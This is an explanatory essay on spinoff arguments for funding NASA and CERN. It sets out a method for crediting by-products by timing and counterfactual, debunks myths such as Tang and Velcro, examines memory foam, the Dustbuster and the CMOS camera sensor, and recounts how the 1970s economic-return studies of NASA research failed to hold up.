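# Spinoff arguments for space exploration and particle physics, and how accurate they are

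## What a spinoff argument claims and how it can be checked

A spinoff is a product, technique or firm that came out of a project built for another purpose. A spinoff argument is the claim that a project deserves its funding at least partly because of its spinoffs. Supporters of space exploration and particle physics have argued this way since the 1960s, mostly to the legislators and ministers who set those fields' budgets.

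NASA is the United States government's agency for spaceflight and aeronautics, founded in 1958. Congress appropriated $24.4 billion for NASA for 2026, and an earlier law provided about $4 billion more for that year, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, operates the world's largest physics laboratory, on the French-Swiss border, where physicists use particle accelerators to study the smallest constituents of matter. Its 25 member states owe it 1.23 billion Swiss francs for 2026, according to CERN's table of contributions.

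Neither institution can sell its main product. Nobody can patent a law of nature, as the physicist Chris Llewellyn Smith pointed out when he was head of CERN, and the uses of a discovery tend to come too late and too unpredictably to reward an investor. Llewellyn Smith (1997) argued in *What's the Use of Basic Science?* that, even with hindsight, the research that led to quantum mechanics would have been a poor commercial investment, although modern electronics depends on it. Economists use the term "spillover" for a benefit of research that reaches people or firms who did not pay for it. When most of the benefit spills over, private investors don't fund the research, so governments have to.

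That explains why no company would build a giant collider, but it does not show that a government should, since many projects that no company would fund are not worth funding. According to Florio and Sirtori (2014), in *The Evaluation of Research Infrastructures*, a coalition of scientists usually tries to convince the funders, often with rhetoric in place of an estimate of net benefit. By-products are useful for this because legislators with no opinion on quarks can still care about medical scanners. NASA's *About Spinoff* says that the agency prepared its first annual reports on commercial uses of its technology for congressional budget hearings. These reports grew into *Spinoff*, the collection of success stories that NASA has published since 1976. Both institutions also have a legal duty to spread their results, NASA under the act that created it and CERN under its founding convention,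 so they would have reason to keep track of by-products even if no budget depended on them.

### Three strengths of the argument

People who cite by-products may be claiming any of three quite different things.

The strong claim is that by-products alone repay the cost. If so, a collider that detected nothing new would still have been a good investment. Jim Bridenstine, then head of NASA, came close to making this claim at a congressional hearing in 2018. According to The American Scholar's *The NASA You Never Hear About*, he said that "the NASA budget always returns far more than the investment" and offered to give "example after example".

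The strong claim needs a social cost-benefit analysis, which compares all of a project's gains and losses to society in money, because no number of examples can establish it. Costs come early and benefits late, so the analyst has to discount later amounts, which means converting them to their value today. An amount due in t years is divided by (1 + r)^t, where r is the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which waiting lowers an amount's value. At 3%, $100 due in ten years counts as about $74 now. The project's net present value is its total discounted benefits minus its total discounted costs. The strong claim holds only if this value is positive when by-products are the only benefits counted.

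That last condition is easy to miss. CERN (2026) states in a brochure that the Future Circular Collider, its proposed next machine, has a positive net present value even under conservative assumptions. But the brochure lists scientific production first among the benefits, ahead of training, industrial spillovers and spinoff companies. A total that includes the science may well be the right one for deciding whether to build, but it is not evidence that the by-products alone would pay for the machine.

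A more moderate claim is that spinoffs lower the net cost of research. Llewellyn Smith called them "a secondary argument" for particle physics, put the contribution to knowledge first, and held that governments should still count the value of spinoffs when they consider what basic science costs. The spinoffs need not cover the full cost on this view, but someone has to estimate their value and judge whether the science is worth what remains.

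The weak claim is that by-products are a welcome extra, and that the project's main purpose must justify all of its funding. Daniel Lockney, who runs NASA's technology transfer programme, seems to hold a similar view. He told The American Scholar that "building a spaceship to then result in a heart device was inefficient", but that since the agency did build the spaceship, it might as well tell people about the device. One genuine case is enough to prove the weak claim, and for the same reason the claim can hardly support a larger budget, or any particular budget.

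Suppose a project costs $10 billion and its by-products are worth $2 billion, both in present value. The strong claim is false, because the by-products are worth $8 billion less than the project costs. The moderate claim is true, and the public has to decide whether the exploration or the physics is worth the remaining $8 billion rather than the full $10 billion. The weak claim is also true, and would be even if the by-products were worth only $2,000.

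Speakers rarely say which claim they are making. When NASA launched the 2026 edition of *Spinoff*, its administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that the agency's work "has always delivered returns well beyond the mission itself", a statement that fits all three claims. *UK reaps significant rewards from CERN membership*, published by the British research funder UKRI, lists the World Wide Web, detectors for medical scanners and touchscreens among the breakthroughs that CERN's technology made possible. If accurate, such a list is good evidence for the weak claim, but readers may easily take it as evidence for the strong one.

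*Pathways to Exploration* (2014), a US National Research Council report on the reasons for human spaceflight, ended up near the moderate position. It concluded that no single rationale seemed to justify the costs and risks, but that the aspirational reasons (the urge to explore, the survival of the species) did argue for continuing when supplemented by practical benefits. The report put no money value on these benefits. It said that a rigorous analysis of the kind a large business would make was beyond its scope, and might be beyond any report. If that is right, nobody can justifiably assert the strong claim about human spaceflight, and the moderate claim rests on judgement.

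### Five checks

Every spinoff claim depends on the project's counterfactual credit, which is the part of a by-product's value that would not have existed, or would have come later, without the project. Five checks help to establish this credit and to decide what follows from it.

The first thing to check is whether the project originated the technology or only used it or made it famous. NASA used Velcro and Teflon but invented neither, as NASA itself has long explained. Official definitions are of limited help because they are broad. NASA's *Spinoff 2026* (2026) lists eight ways a product can qualify. One is that a company sells something it first designed for NASA. Others cover products that NASA staff helped to test, businesses that former employees founded on expertise they gained at the agency, and anything a company developed with NASA's data or software. The agency counts more than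 2,400 technologies since 1976 on this basis. Some of them are arguably not by-products. For example, a firm that uses observations from a government's Earth-observation satellite is benefiting from the satellite's main purpose.

It is also hard to establish how much NASA or CERN contributed to a product. *Spinoff* carries a disclaimer that its stories draw on information from the companies themselves, who acknowledge that NASA technology contributed "wholly or in part" to the product. That phrase covers small contributions as well as large ones. Lockney says that usually NASA supplies a component or an improvement, somebody else makes and sells the device, and there is no way to determine how much of the success belongs to the agency. *Assessment of the socio-economic benefits of CERN activities* (Rosemberg, Brown and colleagues, 2026) similarly finds that benefits typically result from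 joint efforts, even when they originated at CERN.

Joint efforts can also lead to double counting. If a scanner needed a detector from one laboratory and software from another, each laboratory can truthfully say that the scanner would not exist without its work. Adding the two claims together counts the scanner twice, so the laboratories' lists can credit them with more than the scanner is worth, even though each entry may be accurate on its own.

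Timing, the third check, is where most of the money is. Few inventions depend so completely on one project that the world would never have had them otherwise. More often the project brought the invention forward, and the credit it deserves is the value of having the thing sooner. This can be worked out. Let PV be the present value of the invention's whole stream of benefits, counted from the date when it actually arrived. Without the project the same stream would have begun k years later, so every amount in it would have shrunk by a further factor of (1 + r)^k, and the stream would have been worth PV × (1 + r)^−k. The credit is the difference:

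credit = PV × (1 − (1 + r)^−k)

If a project brings an invention forward by three years and the discount rate is 3%, then 1.03^3 is 1.0927, its inverse is 0.915, and the project is credited with about 8.5% of the invention's present value. For an invention worth $10 billion to society, that is roughly $850 million, which is a large sum but less than a tenth of what an enthusiast would quote. The share rises to about 26% for ten years and 77% for fifty, and reaches the full value only if the invention would never have been made without the project.

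The formula holds only if the later version would have been as good, as cheap and as widely available as the earlier one, and its benefits would have followed the same course after the delay. If a company would have produced the invention three years later and charged heavily for it, the project deserves more than 8.5%. It deserves less if the later version would have been better.

If benefits stay level from year to year and never end, the credit equals the benefits of the k years gained, which gives a rough test of published figures. Llewellyn Smith and the economist John Kay once estimated what Britain gained from Faraday, Maxwell and others bringing electricity forward by one year. They assumed that national income would be at least 5% lower without electricity, and arrived at £20 billion or more in 1985 money, roughly one year's worth of that 5%.

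It is hard to estimate k because nobody can observe what would have happened without the project. One approach is to ask people who might know. The economist Edwin Mansfield asked research executives at 75 large American firms what share of their new products they could not have developed "without substantial delay" in the absence of recent academic research. From their answers, he derived a 28% return on public investment in basic science. Llewellyn Smith had good reason to welcome this figure, but he advised treating it with great caution. The executives were guessing, and "substantial" could mean two years or twenty. Rival inventors are usually better evidence, because k is small if another team was close to the same result.

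The fourth check is to ask what else the money would have produced, and many lists of spinoffs fail it. Economists call the value of the best forgone alternative the opportunity cost. Llewellyn Smith wrote that it would be very surprising if spending on CERN's scale produced no spinoffs, and that similar sums spent on other high technology would produce them too. *The future of humans in space* (Waldman, 2014) quotes the National Research Council's committee making a similar point, that the practical benefits of sending people into space "are not unique to human spaceflight". The astronomer Carl Sagan went further, saying that anyone who wants a household appliance can develop it directly for far less than the price of a Moon mission.

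Even good data on a by-product may not show whether other spending would have produced the same benefit. Firms that won their first CERN order between 2016 and 2024 saw turnover rise by 14% on average within five years, compared with similar firms that had no dealings with the laboratory, according to CERN's summary of the study by Rosemberg and colleagues. The comparison group makes this far better evidence of what a CERN order does for a firm than a supplier's testimonial. But it doesn't show whether an equally demanding order from a hospital or a power company would have done as much.

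The last check, which applies when an institution wants money for something new, is whether past by-products predict those of the next project. This question matters now for CERN, whose council aims to be able to decide by 2028 whether to build a larger accelerator (Nikhef, *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028*, 2026). Collections of successes are a poor basis for such a forecast because they leave out the transfers that failed. *Spinoff* focuses on products that reached the market, and The American Scholar notes that many studies of NASA's economic value draw on its stories.

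Llewellyn Smith's own case for basic science makes the forecasting problem worse. He argued that governments cannot sensibly steer research towards economic payoffs, because innovations are improbable and so are correct predictions of them. If he is right, an advocate cannot credibly promise that the next collider will yield another World Wide Web. But he also suggested that particle physics is especially good at producing spinoffs because it needs very sophisticated equipment that nobody sells, which supports a more modest claim. Whether a project needs such equipment can be checked in advance. A project that requires its suppliers to make things they have never made has a better claim to future spinoffs than one that mostly buys what is already on the market.

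### When a by-product may do harm

The checks so far assume that by-products are good, which is safe enough for memory foam or a medical scanner but much less safe in artificial intelligence. Alignment research is work meant to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, without harmful aims. It can also produce capability gains, which are increases in what an AI system can do, whatever people use it for. Some people regard faster progress in AI as a danger in itself. The five checks still apply unchanged, but the value of the by-product may now be negative. The timing formula then gives the share of the harm to attribute to the research. For example, research that brings a harmful capability forward by three years is responsible for about 8.5% of the harm at a 3% discount rate. The assumption that only the timing changes is also weaker here, because an earlier arrival may leave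 people less time to prepare and so make the harm larger.

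## Tang, Teflon, Velcro and the products NASA did help create

Tang, Velcro and Teflon are the products people most often credit to NASA by mistake, according to The American Scholar. Other people invented all three before NASA existed. On a correction page that was online by January 2009, NASA also disclaimed credit for bar codes, quartz clocks, smoke detectors, cordless power tools and magnetic resonance imaging.

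### Things NASA bought

Tang is an orange-flavoured drink powder that General Foods developed in 1957, a year before Congress created NASA. It sold poorly until 1962, when NASA chose it for John Glenn's eating experiments on the first American flight into orbit.

Teflon also predates NASA. DuPont chemists studying refrigerants made it by accident in 1938, and the Manhattan Project used it during the Second World War, according to Invention & Technology's *NASA Spinoffs* (2008). NASA later used it in heat shields, space suits and cargo hold linings. NASA did create a related spinoff. For the Apollo suits, it developed a fabric of woven glass fibre coated with Teflon, and the firm Birdair has since used the same material for roofs, including that of a football stadium in Qatar, according to Bandari's *Giant Leaps in Innovation* (2019).

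The Swiss engineer George de Mestral invented Velcro in the 1940s after looking closely at the burrs that had stuck to his clothes on a walk. Apollo astronauts used it to stop pens, food and equipment from floating away.

The pen that works in weightlessness has a slightly better claim to being a spinoff. Paul Fisher developed it with his own money, according to The Museum of Flight's *Debunking NASA Space Spin-off Myths*. Its sealed, pressurised cartridge pushes thick ink to the ball whichever way up the pen is. NASA tested it for about two years, bought it at $2.95 apiece and first flew it on Apollo 7 in 1968. The agency's definition of a spinoff includes products that its staff made a significant contribution to testing, so the pen might qualify, though mainly because the definition is so broad.

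NASA did give some of these products valuable publicity, but most of that value went to the manufacturers. Shoppers are hardly better off if they buy Tang instead of another drink because Glenn drank it.

### Older inventions that NASA improved

NASA paid for special versions of quartz clocks, smoke detectors and bar codes, all of which already existed. The first quartz clock dates from 1927. In the late 1960s NASA and a company built a very accurate one, which was sold for a few years. NASA also made a smoke detector with adjustable sensitivity for Skylab, the American space station of the 1970s. Honeywell sold it to households, who could lower the sensitivity while cooking to avoid false alarms, but NASA says it is no longer available. Bar codes were patented in 1952, and NASA contributed a label tough enough for space shuttle parts.

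In each case, NASA deserves credit only for the extra value of the special version, for as long as people used it. An adjustable smoke detector may be worth a few dollars more than an ordinary one. That extra value doesn't include the lives that smoke detectors have saved, although people who hear NASA linked to smoke detectors will probably think of those lives.

Cordless tools also predate NASA's involvement with them. Black & Decker unveiled a cordless drill in 1961 and a cordless hedge trimmer in 1962, according to Black+Decker. In the mid-1960s, Martin Marietta, a NASA contractor, hired the company to design tools for astronauts, including a wrench that could turn a bolt in weightlessness without spinning the person who held it.

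### Why the legends last

People credit NASA with Tang, Teflon and Velcro partly because these products are easy to understand. *The American Scholar* notes that "Tang is Tang on Earth and in space", whereas a real transfer may take a page to explain. NASA helped John Deere develop self-driving tractors in the early 2000s, but the connection was so obscure that *Spinoff*'s writers uncovered it only in 2016. The public therefore gives NASA too much credit for products astronauts visibly used and too little for components and software.

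Advertisers have good reason to keep the legends going. Tang appeared in space-themed commercials through the 1960s and 1970s. The mattress company Tempur-Pedic tells customers in *Tempur material from space to sleep* that NASA began work on its foam to protect astronauts from the forces of launch and return. The foam did come from NASA, but NASA's own record describes it as padding for aircraft seats.

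Officials and writers also help spread these legends. A NASA public relations officer wrongly told the press that Alan Shepard, the first American in space, had said "A-OK" during his flight, and journalists liked the phrase and repeated it. People who correct legends make mistakes too. Invention & Technology states that Tang flew only once, with Glenn, while The Museum of Flight says it flew on later missions and on the International Space Station. The museum also calls Shepard the first human to fly through space, but that was Yuri Gagarin.

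Bandari makes a more serious error in the same article that debunks Tang, Teflon and Velcro, writing that NASA's work leads to nearly 2,000 new spinoff technologies each year. In 2019 that was roughly the total for all editions of *Spinoff* since 1976, so the yearly figure is about forty times too high.

### Moon pictures and medical scanners

NASA does claim a part in medical scanners, though it denies having invented magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). In the mid-1960s its Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) developed digital image processing to enhance pictures of the Moon. NASA says medicine uses the technique to create and enhance images of organs, as in computed tomography (CT, or CAT scanning) and MRI. A hurried reader could easily conclude from this that both scanners grew out of Moon photographs.

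NASA's work on image enhancement doesn't show that CT and MRI came from NASA, because these scanners produce images in a different way. In enhancement, a computer adjusts the brightness values of an existing picture to bring out faint detail. A CT scanner measures how much of an X-ray beam gets through the body along many different lines, then calculates the cross-section that would account for those measurements. MRI calculates its image from radio signals that atomic nuclei give off in a strong magnetic field. Godfrey Hounsfield developed the CT scanner at the British company EMI, and Paul Lauterbur and Peter Mansfield shared a Nobel Prize for their work on MRI.

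Image enhancement can still make a scan easier to read, so NASA may well be right that elements of its technology have gone into MRI. If so, it deserves some credit for the quality of some images. To claim partial credit for the scanners' existence, NASA would have to show that their developers relied on JPL's methods and could not have got similar ones elsewhere.

The novelist Robert Heinlein told Congress in 1979 that without space spinoffs he would be dead or "a human vegetable", according to The American Scholar. He testified that doctors had examined his heart with equipment derived from the image enhancer used on pictures of Mars. Although Heinlein had good reason to say the equipment helped him, he could hardly know what his hospital would have had without missions to Mars.

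### Temper foam and the Moon drill

Temper foam, now better known as memory foam, is a genuine NASA invention. NASA's *Foam Cushioning* attributes it to a contractor at the agency's Ames Research Center who wanted aircraft seat padding that would protect people in a crash and spread their weight evenly. Published dates for the invention range from 1966 to the 1970s.

Others used private money to turn the foam NASA had funded into a mattress. According to Space Foundation's *Infinitely Adaptable TEMPUR Material®*, NASA published the formula in the 1980s, and two Swedish entrepreneurs then worked with a Danish company on the foam and how to manufacture it. They released their first mattress in 1991, more than twenty years after the usual dates for the foam's invention.

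The foam is a weak spinoff argument for space exploration because NASA paid for its development to get a better cushion for aeroplanes. This supports paying for useful things directly, but has little bearing on whether to send people to the Moon.

The Dustbuster, a hand-held vacuum cleaner, did benefit from work for the Apollo programme. In 1971, Apollo 15 astronauts took core samples on the Moon using a drill with a Black & Decker power head. The drill had to be light and carry its own power supply, so the company wrote a computer program to design a motor that would use as little electricity as possible. Black & Decker used the program, and what it had learnt from the project, when it developed the Dustbuster, which went on sale in 1979. Gantz, who designed the cleaner, describes it in *The Dustbuster* as the most successful product in the company's history.

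NASA's money paid for a drill, a design program and some experience with efficient motors. Black & Decker supplied the idea of a cordless vacuum cleaner, the design, the factories and the marketing. The company had been selling battery-powered tools for ten years before Apollo 15 and had good reason to want better motors, so it might well have reached the same product somewhat later. Some accounts overstate NASA's role. NASA's *Dustbuster* credits the Apollo partnership with "a line of consumer, medical and industrial hand-held cordless tools", and the Space Foundation's *Cordless Tools* refers to "entire lines". Neither makes clear that the cordless drill and the hedge trimmer came before the partnership.

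### The camera chip

The strongest case is probably the image sensor in mobile phones. This chip has a grid of light-sensitive pixels, each of which collects electric charge in proportion to the light that falls on it. In 1990 nearly all good electronic cameras used a charge-coupled device (CCD), which Bell Labs had invented in 1969. A CCD moves the charge from pixel to pixel until it reaches the corner of the chip, where a single amplifier measures it. *Camera-on-a-Chip* (Fossum, 2013) compares this to measuring rainfall on a football field by passing buckets along rows of people. The charge from one pixel may be moved thousands of times, so almost none can be lost at each step. Radiation in space increased these losses. CCDs also needed a lot of power and a special manufacturing process.

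Eric Fossum, an engineer who joined JPL in 1990, and his team gave each pixel its own amplifier, so the charge had to move only once, inside the pixel. The circuit could then measure the voltage before and after the charge arrived and subtract one reading from the other, which removed much of the electrical noise. The chip could be made with CMOS (complementary metal-oxide semiconductor), the standard process for making computer chips, so the rest of the camera's electronics could go on the same piece of silicon.

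It is less clear who paid for the crucial step. NASA's *Technology Originally Developed for Space Missions Now Integral to Everyday Life* (2026) states that JPL and NASA funded the original work. According to Fossum, however, JPL's management turned down an internal proposal to study such sensors because of the cost, and part of the money for the first chips came, mostly "under the table", from a low-power electronics project of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. NASA funded the full camera-on-a-chip once the first chips had worked, in 1993.

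Fossum, Mendis and Kemeny assigned the invention in their patent, *Active pixel sensor with intra-pixel charge transfer*, to Caltech, which gave NASA a licence. According to the patent's statement of origin, the work was done under a NASA contract, but Caltech runs all of JPL under such a contract, so the statement fits both accounts. It does confirm that the invention came out of a NASA laboratory, which Velcro did not.

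Others had worked on similar sensors before JPL. Peter Noble, at the British company Plessey, proposed a pixel with its own amplifier in the 1960s, when transistors were still too unstable for it to work well. In 1989 a team under Peter Denyer announced the world's first single-chip CMOS video camera, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Peter Denyer (1953-2010)*. Fossum, Teranishi and Theuwissen (2024), in *Digital Image Sensor Evolution and New Frontiers*, describe the Edinburgh cameras, and similar work at Linköping in Sweden, as cheap, lower-performance devices with a simpler kind of pixel. JPL's contribution was good image quality, and nearly all CMOS sensors now move charge within the pixel as Fossum's did.

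Much work remained after 1993. Kodak and JPL adapted a better light-detecting element that Japan's NEC had invented for CCDs. Fossum and Sabrina Kemeny founded a company, Photobit, which applied for more than 100 patents of its own and relied on design contracts for income, some of them from federal agencies. Micron bought Photobit's assets in 2001 and supplied the factories and capital. Manufacturers now make five to seven billion CMOS sensors a year.

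JPL's share of the sensor's value depends on how much later others would have developed it. Cheap single-chip cameras were already being developed in Edinburgh, and transistors had improved enough for anyone who tried the old idea to make it work. But when Fossum defended the new sensor at a specialist workshop in 1993, only a few people in the audience thought it worth exploring, which suggests that rivals were not about to build it. Readers may want to give this account slightly less weight because Fossum is the inventor and a co-author of the 2024 history. If the delay would have been five years, the timing formula with a 3% discount rate gives JPL a share of about 14%. That is a very large amount for a device in billions of phones, but *Spinoff* readers may have assumed that JPL was responsible for the sensor's full value.

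NASA itself was slow to use the CMOS sensor. Fossum writes that JPL's CCD specialists steered scientists away from it for years, and that NASA began using it on science missions only 15 to 20 years after its invention, long after the European Space Agency did. The Perseverance rover took about 20 CMOS cameras to Mars in 2021.

### How *Spinoff* chooses its cases

Congress influenced *Spinoff* from the beginning. In the 1970s members of the House science committee complained that NASA was doing too little to publicise its useful inventions, and one of them, Bob Casey of Texas, told NASA's leaders to prepare for problems "such as waste treatment". The first edition, in 1976, had 56 items, including a sewage plant that used JPL technology. Jim Bridenstine, then head of NASA, told The American Scholar that "we put that together really for the Hill", meaning Congress.

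Companies can submit their own cases to the editors, and NASA's *You Can Be Featured in Spinoff* invited them to report their "success story" on a form. The staff also look for forgotten connections, as they did with the tractors. NASA has used a separate word, "success", for technology that helps the public but isn't for sale, such as a technique that restored fire-damaged art.

The 2026 edition is the fiftieth, so the total of more than 2,400 technologies comes to about 48 a year. One entry in it concerns nitinol, an alloy that returns to its original shape when heated. NASA credits a Navy laboratory with discovering the alloy's properties in 1959. NASA tested it in the late 1960s and published the results in 1972, and the company Metalwerks based its nitinol products on them. The entry is accurate, and NASA probably did save the company some work, but nitinol counts as one technology in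 the total, the same as the camera chip.

This is one reason the list cannot yield a rate of return, which is the benefits minus the costs, divided by the costs. A count of products gives neither amount. The same list of 48 products a year would be worth $48 million if they brought society an average of $1 million each, or $4.8 billion if they averaged $100 million. To repay NASA's 2026 appropriation of $24.4 billion through these products alone, they would have to average about $500 million each, after deducting companies' development costs and any benefits that would have occurred anyway. A few products may be worth that much, but it is hard to believe that the average one is.

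The total can also only grow, since products that are no longer sold stay in the count. Some products turn out to be harmful. In the Apollo years NASA developed inflatable suits that pushed blood towards an astronaut's brain, and American ambulances later carried them for patients who were bleeding heavily. By the 1990s studies had raised concerns that the suits could restrict breathing and damage tissue, and by 2000 emergency teams were no longer advised to use them. Doctors then tried a version without inflation on women bleeding after childbirth. In a study in Egypt and Nigeria it cut blood loss by more than half, and the cheapest model costs about 40 cents per use. Estimates of this spinoff's value would therefore differ greatly between 1985, 2000 and today.

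NASA has its own reason not to publish a total. The American Scholar points out that critics would only insist that any figure the agency named should be higher.

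## The 1970s studies that claimed large returns on NASA research

Economists can also estimate the value of NASA's by-products without listing them, by trying to work out how much of the whole economy's growth NASA's research caused. NASA paid for two large studies of this kind in the 1970s, and the first is the source of the claim that every dollar spent on space returns seven dollars. If the method worked, it would be a good test of the strong claim that by-products alone repay the cost, because national output includes obscure by-products as well as famous ones.

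### Seven dollars for one

The Midwest Research Institute, a contract research organisation in Kansas City, did the first study for the NASA office that promoted wider use of the agency's technology. *Measuring the Economic Impact of Federal Research and Development Investment*, a mid-1980s review by the economist Hertzfeld, describes the method. The institute's team took the growth in American productivity and subtracted what extra labour and capital could explain. Economists call the remainder "the residual" and often treat it as a rough measure of technological progress. The team then removed the effects of other changes, such as those in education, health and working hours, and attributed whatever remained to research and development (R&D). As Evans pointed out in *The Economic Impact of NASA R&D Spending* (1976), this method attributed 60% of technological progress to R&D, though nobody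 had measured R&D's effect directly.

Finally, the team compared these gains with R&D spending in earlier years. It concluded that a dollar spent on R&D returned, over the following 18 years, slightly more than seven dollars of gross national product (GNP), the value of everything a country's residents produce in a year.

Midwest Research Institute's *Economic Impact of Stimulated Technological Activity* (1971) reports a return of more than seven dollars, within just under 20 years, for each dollar invested in R&D of any kind, public or private. To get a figure for NASA, the team assumed that the agency's research paid as well as the average and scaled the national result down to NASA's share of the spending. The same calculation would give seven to one for any agency, including one whose research had never produced anything useful.

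Published totals for the return on NASA spending differ. Hertzfeld reports that $29 billion spent between 1959 and 1969 would return $207 billion by 1987, a yearly return of 33%. A paper by Jerome Schnee of Rutgers University, quoted at length in Sheppardson's *R+D Payback Studies* (1988), gives a return of $181 billion by 1987 on spending of $25 billion, including $52 billion by 1970. Schnee's spending figure is in 1958 dollars. His spending and return figures are both about an eighth lower than Hertzfeld's, so the two estimates are probably the same one in dollars of different years. Both give a ratio of a little over seven. AviationPros' *Impact of the space program* later gives the institute's ratio as 7.5 to 1, and also states that the space programme returned $8 for every $1.

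A seven-dollar return is not absurd for research in general. Clancy's *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* reports that Jones and Summers (2021) also concluded that an average R&D dollar probably generates several dollars in benefits, and notes that this figure too combines government and private R&D. But NASA's spending was far from average. By the agency's own estimate, about 91% of its budget went on development, mostly engineering and building space vehicles, and only about 9% on basic research. A company can sell the washing machine it develops, but a Moon rocket raises productivity only if somebody finds another use for what its builders learnt. NASA's research may have had a higher or lower return than average, and a study that assumes an average return can't show which.

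At least one of the study's faults lowers the estimated return instead of inflating it. The team assumed that R&D yields nothing after 18 years, but Hertzfeld objects that knowledge does not expire, since later inventors build on it.

### The Chase equation

Michael Evans of Chase Econometric Associates, an economic forecasting firm, tried to measure NASA's effect separately. His equation, with simplified symbols, was:

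γ = −1.81 + 0.426 N + 0.074 O + 0.031 M − 0.157 C

Here γ is the yearly growth in the economy's potential output that labour and capital do not explain. N is NASA's R&D spending as a share of GNP, averaged over several earlier years, and O is the same measure for all other R&D. M measures the mix of high- and low-technology industries, and C measures how close the economy was to full capacity, both relative to their averages. Evans estimated the coefficients by regression, which finds the values that make the equation best fit the data. He had fifteen observations, one for each year from 1960 to 1974, and the equation accounted for 88% of the variation in γ.

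Taken at face value, the figures of 0.426 for NASA research and 0.074 for other research mean that a dollar of NASA research raised productivity almost six times as much as a dollar of other research. Most of that other research had far more to do with making things people buy.

Evans also specified how long research takes to affect productivity, using yearly weights that rise, peak and then fall over six years. The table shows the effect of one extra dollar that NASA spends in 1975. The yearly gains are 4.26 times the running total of the weights, and they begin in 1979, two years later than the weights alone would imply.

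| Year | Share of the effect arriving | Running total | Extra GNP that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 0.061 | 0.061 | $0.26 |
| 1980 | 0.164 | 0.225 | $0.96 |
| 1981 | 0.220 | 0.445 | $1.90 |
| 1982 | 0.232 | 0.677 | $2.88 |
| 1983 | 0.200 | 0.877 | $3.74 |
| 1984 | 0.123 | 1.000 | $4.26 |

After 1984 the dollar goes on yielding $4.26 every year for ever, because the model has no way for productivity to slip back. The rate of return is the discount rate r at which all these gains together are worth exactly the dollar spent:

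1 = 0.26/(1+r)^5 + 0.96/(1+r)^6 + 1.90/(1+r)^7 + 2.88/(1+r)^8 + 3.74/(1+r)^9 + 4.26/(r(1+r)^9)

The last term covers 1984 and every later year. Solving the equation gives a rate of about 43%. If the gains stop after 1984, the rate falls only to 38%, because discounting at such high rates makes gains in distant years worth very little.

The gains in the table add up to $14, which is the "14 to 1" return that people sometimes quote from the study. This ratio depends on how many years are counted, and adding one more year would raise it to more than 18 to 1.

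Evans then used the result in Chase's model of the whole American economy. He assumed that NASA would spend an extra $1 billion a year, in 1958 dollars, from 1975 to 1984. By the end of that period, GNP would be $23 billion (2%) higher and there would be 800,000 more jobs. The $23 billion is the gain in a single year, after ten years of extra spending, so dividing it by one year's $1 billion overstates the return. Hertzfeld gives the gain over the whole decade as $83 billion, or 8.3 times the $10 billion spent.

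A simple check suggests an error in the estimate. If each dollar permanently adds $4.26 a year to GNP, then the $25 billion that NASA spent up to 1969 should eventually have added about $106 billion a year. That is about an eighth of American GNP in 1975, which was $821 billion in the same 1958 dollars. This would be a remarkable effect for an agency whose research spending, by Hertzfeld's figure, was about 0.25% of GNP.

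NASA used results like these. A publication on the Space Shuttle, reproduced in American Spacecraft's *Economic Impacts of Space Shuttle*, cites "several recent studies" without naming them. It argues that economic by-products and other accomplishments "should weigh heavily" in decisions about the Shuttle's funding.

### Why the estimate collapsed

Evans conceded that some of his results might be controversial, and documented his data so that others could check them. The checks went badly.

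Fifteen observations are very few for an equation with five coefficients and a pattern of delays. They also cover only one steep rise in NASA's budget, for Apollo, and the fall that followed, so anything else that rose and fell at about the right time could have produced the same correlation. Hertzfeld suspects the ordinary business cycle did so, and notes that the capacity variable, rather than research, drives equations of this kind.

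Chase also tried about 60 versions of the equation and chose the one that looked best, without documenting the choice well. This undermines the usual tests of significance, because trying many versions makes a false positive more likely. At the common 5% threshold, about one test in twenty will detect an effect when none exists, so 60 independent tests would produce about three false positives. That figure is only a rough guide here, because Chase's versions resembled one another.

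NASA's research was also too small for its effect to show up in national figures. Its whole budget in 1975 was $3.2 billion. If that money had earned a very good return of 30% a year, it would have added roughly $1 billion, or 0.06%, to a GNP of about $1,530 billion. Hertzfeld points out that the error in measuring GNP was larger than NASA's entire research budget.

The period was also too short, because much of what Apollo's engineers had learnt could hardly have affected national productivity by 1974. Among 87 inventions that Hertzfeld examined, an average of 5.2 years passed between a contractor's first NASA money and the first reported commercial use, and important products can take 20 years or more to spread.

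Even a solid correlation between NASA spending and economic growth would not have shown that the spending caused the growth. A fast-growing economy brings in more tax revenue, and a government with more revenue may spend more on its space agency.

Senator William Proxmire asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, to review the study. GAO's *NASA Report May Overstate the Economic Benefits of Research and Development Spending* (1977) calls the study useful as exploratory research but says that Chase had not convincingly proved the benefits were as large as it claimed. GAO also traced $21 billion of the $23 billion to improved technology and productivity, so nearly all of the total depended on the fifteen-point regression. According to Hertzfeld, the reviewers found the equation very unstable.

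In 1980 NASA had Chase repeat the work with newer data and a longer period. An exact repeat was impossible because statisticians had since revised all the original data series. The analysts also found that some of the first study's variables did not measure what they were meant to. This time the estimated effect of NASA's research on productivity was not statistically different from zero.

NASA's research may still have had real benefits, since the method could easily miss them. Based on other evidence, Hertzfeld considers it irrefutable that the research raised long-term productivity. But the reason to believe that the effect was enormous was the 43% figure, which the firm that produced it failed to reproduce in 1980. People who quote the figure today should at least mention that failure.

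NASA also asked the US Bureau of Labor Statistics to look for the effect industry by industry, where it might be easier to see. NASA's research was associated with higher productivity in three industries and lower productivity in 33, with no detectable link in the other 16. At the 90% confidence level the bureau used, chance alone would produce two or three positive results among 52 industries, so the three it found are weak evidence that NASA's research raised productivity.

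Few people would conclude from the other 33 that the space programme damaged most of American industry. The bureau attributed these results partly to coincidence, because the period began at a peak of the business cycle and ended in a trough. It also suspected that its NASA variable reflected government demand for goods more than advances in knowledge. These are good explanations, but they apply just as well to Chase's positive result, which came from almost the same years. Across the economy, the bureau estimated a return of 15% to 30% on private R&D and zero to 5% on government R&D. These estimates contained so much statistical noise that Hertzfeld treats any conclusion as extremely tentative. Later economists have looked for causes more directly. Florida State University's *FSU Researcher Provides New Insight Into Economic Outcomes* describes one method, which identifies industries and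 counties that already specialised in space-related research before NASA's money arrived.

### Studies of single inventions

Hertzfeld wanted economists to keep studying the returns on NASA research. He thought the national studies helped organise the question, but he was more comfortable with well-executed studies of particular inventions, where an analyst can see who used a product and what it saved them.

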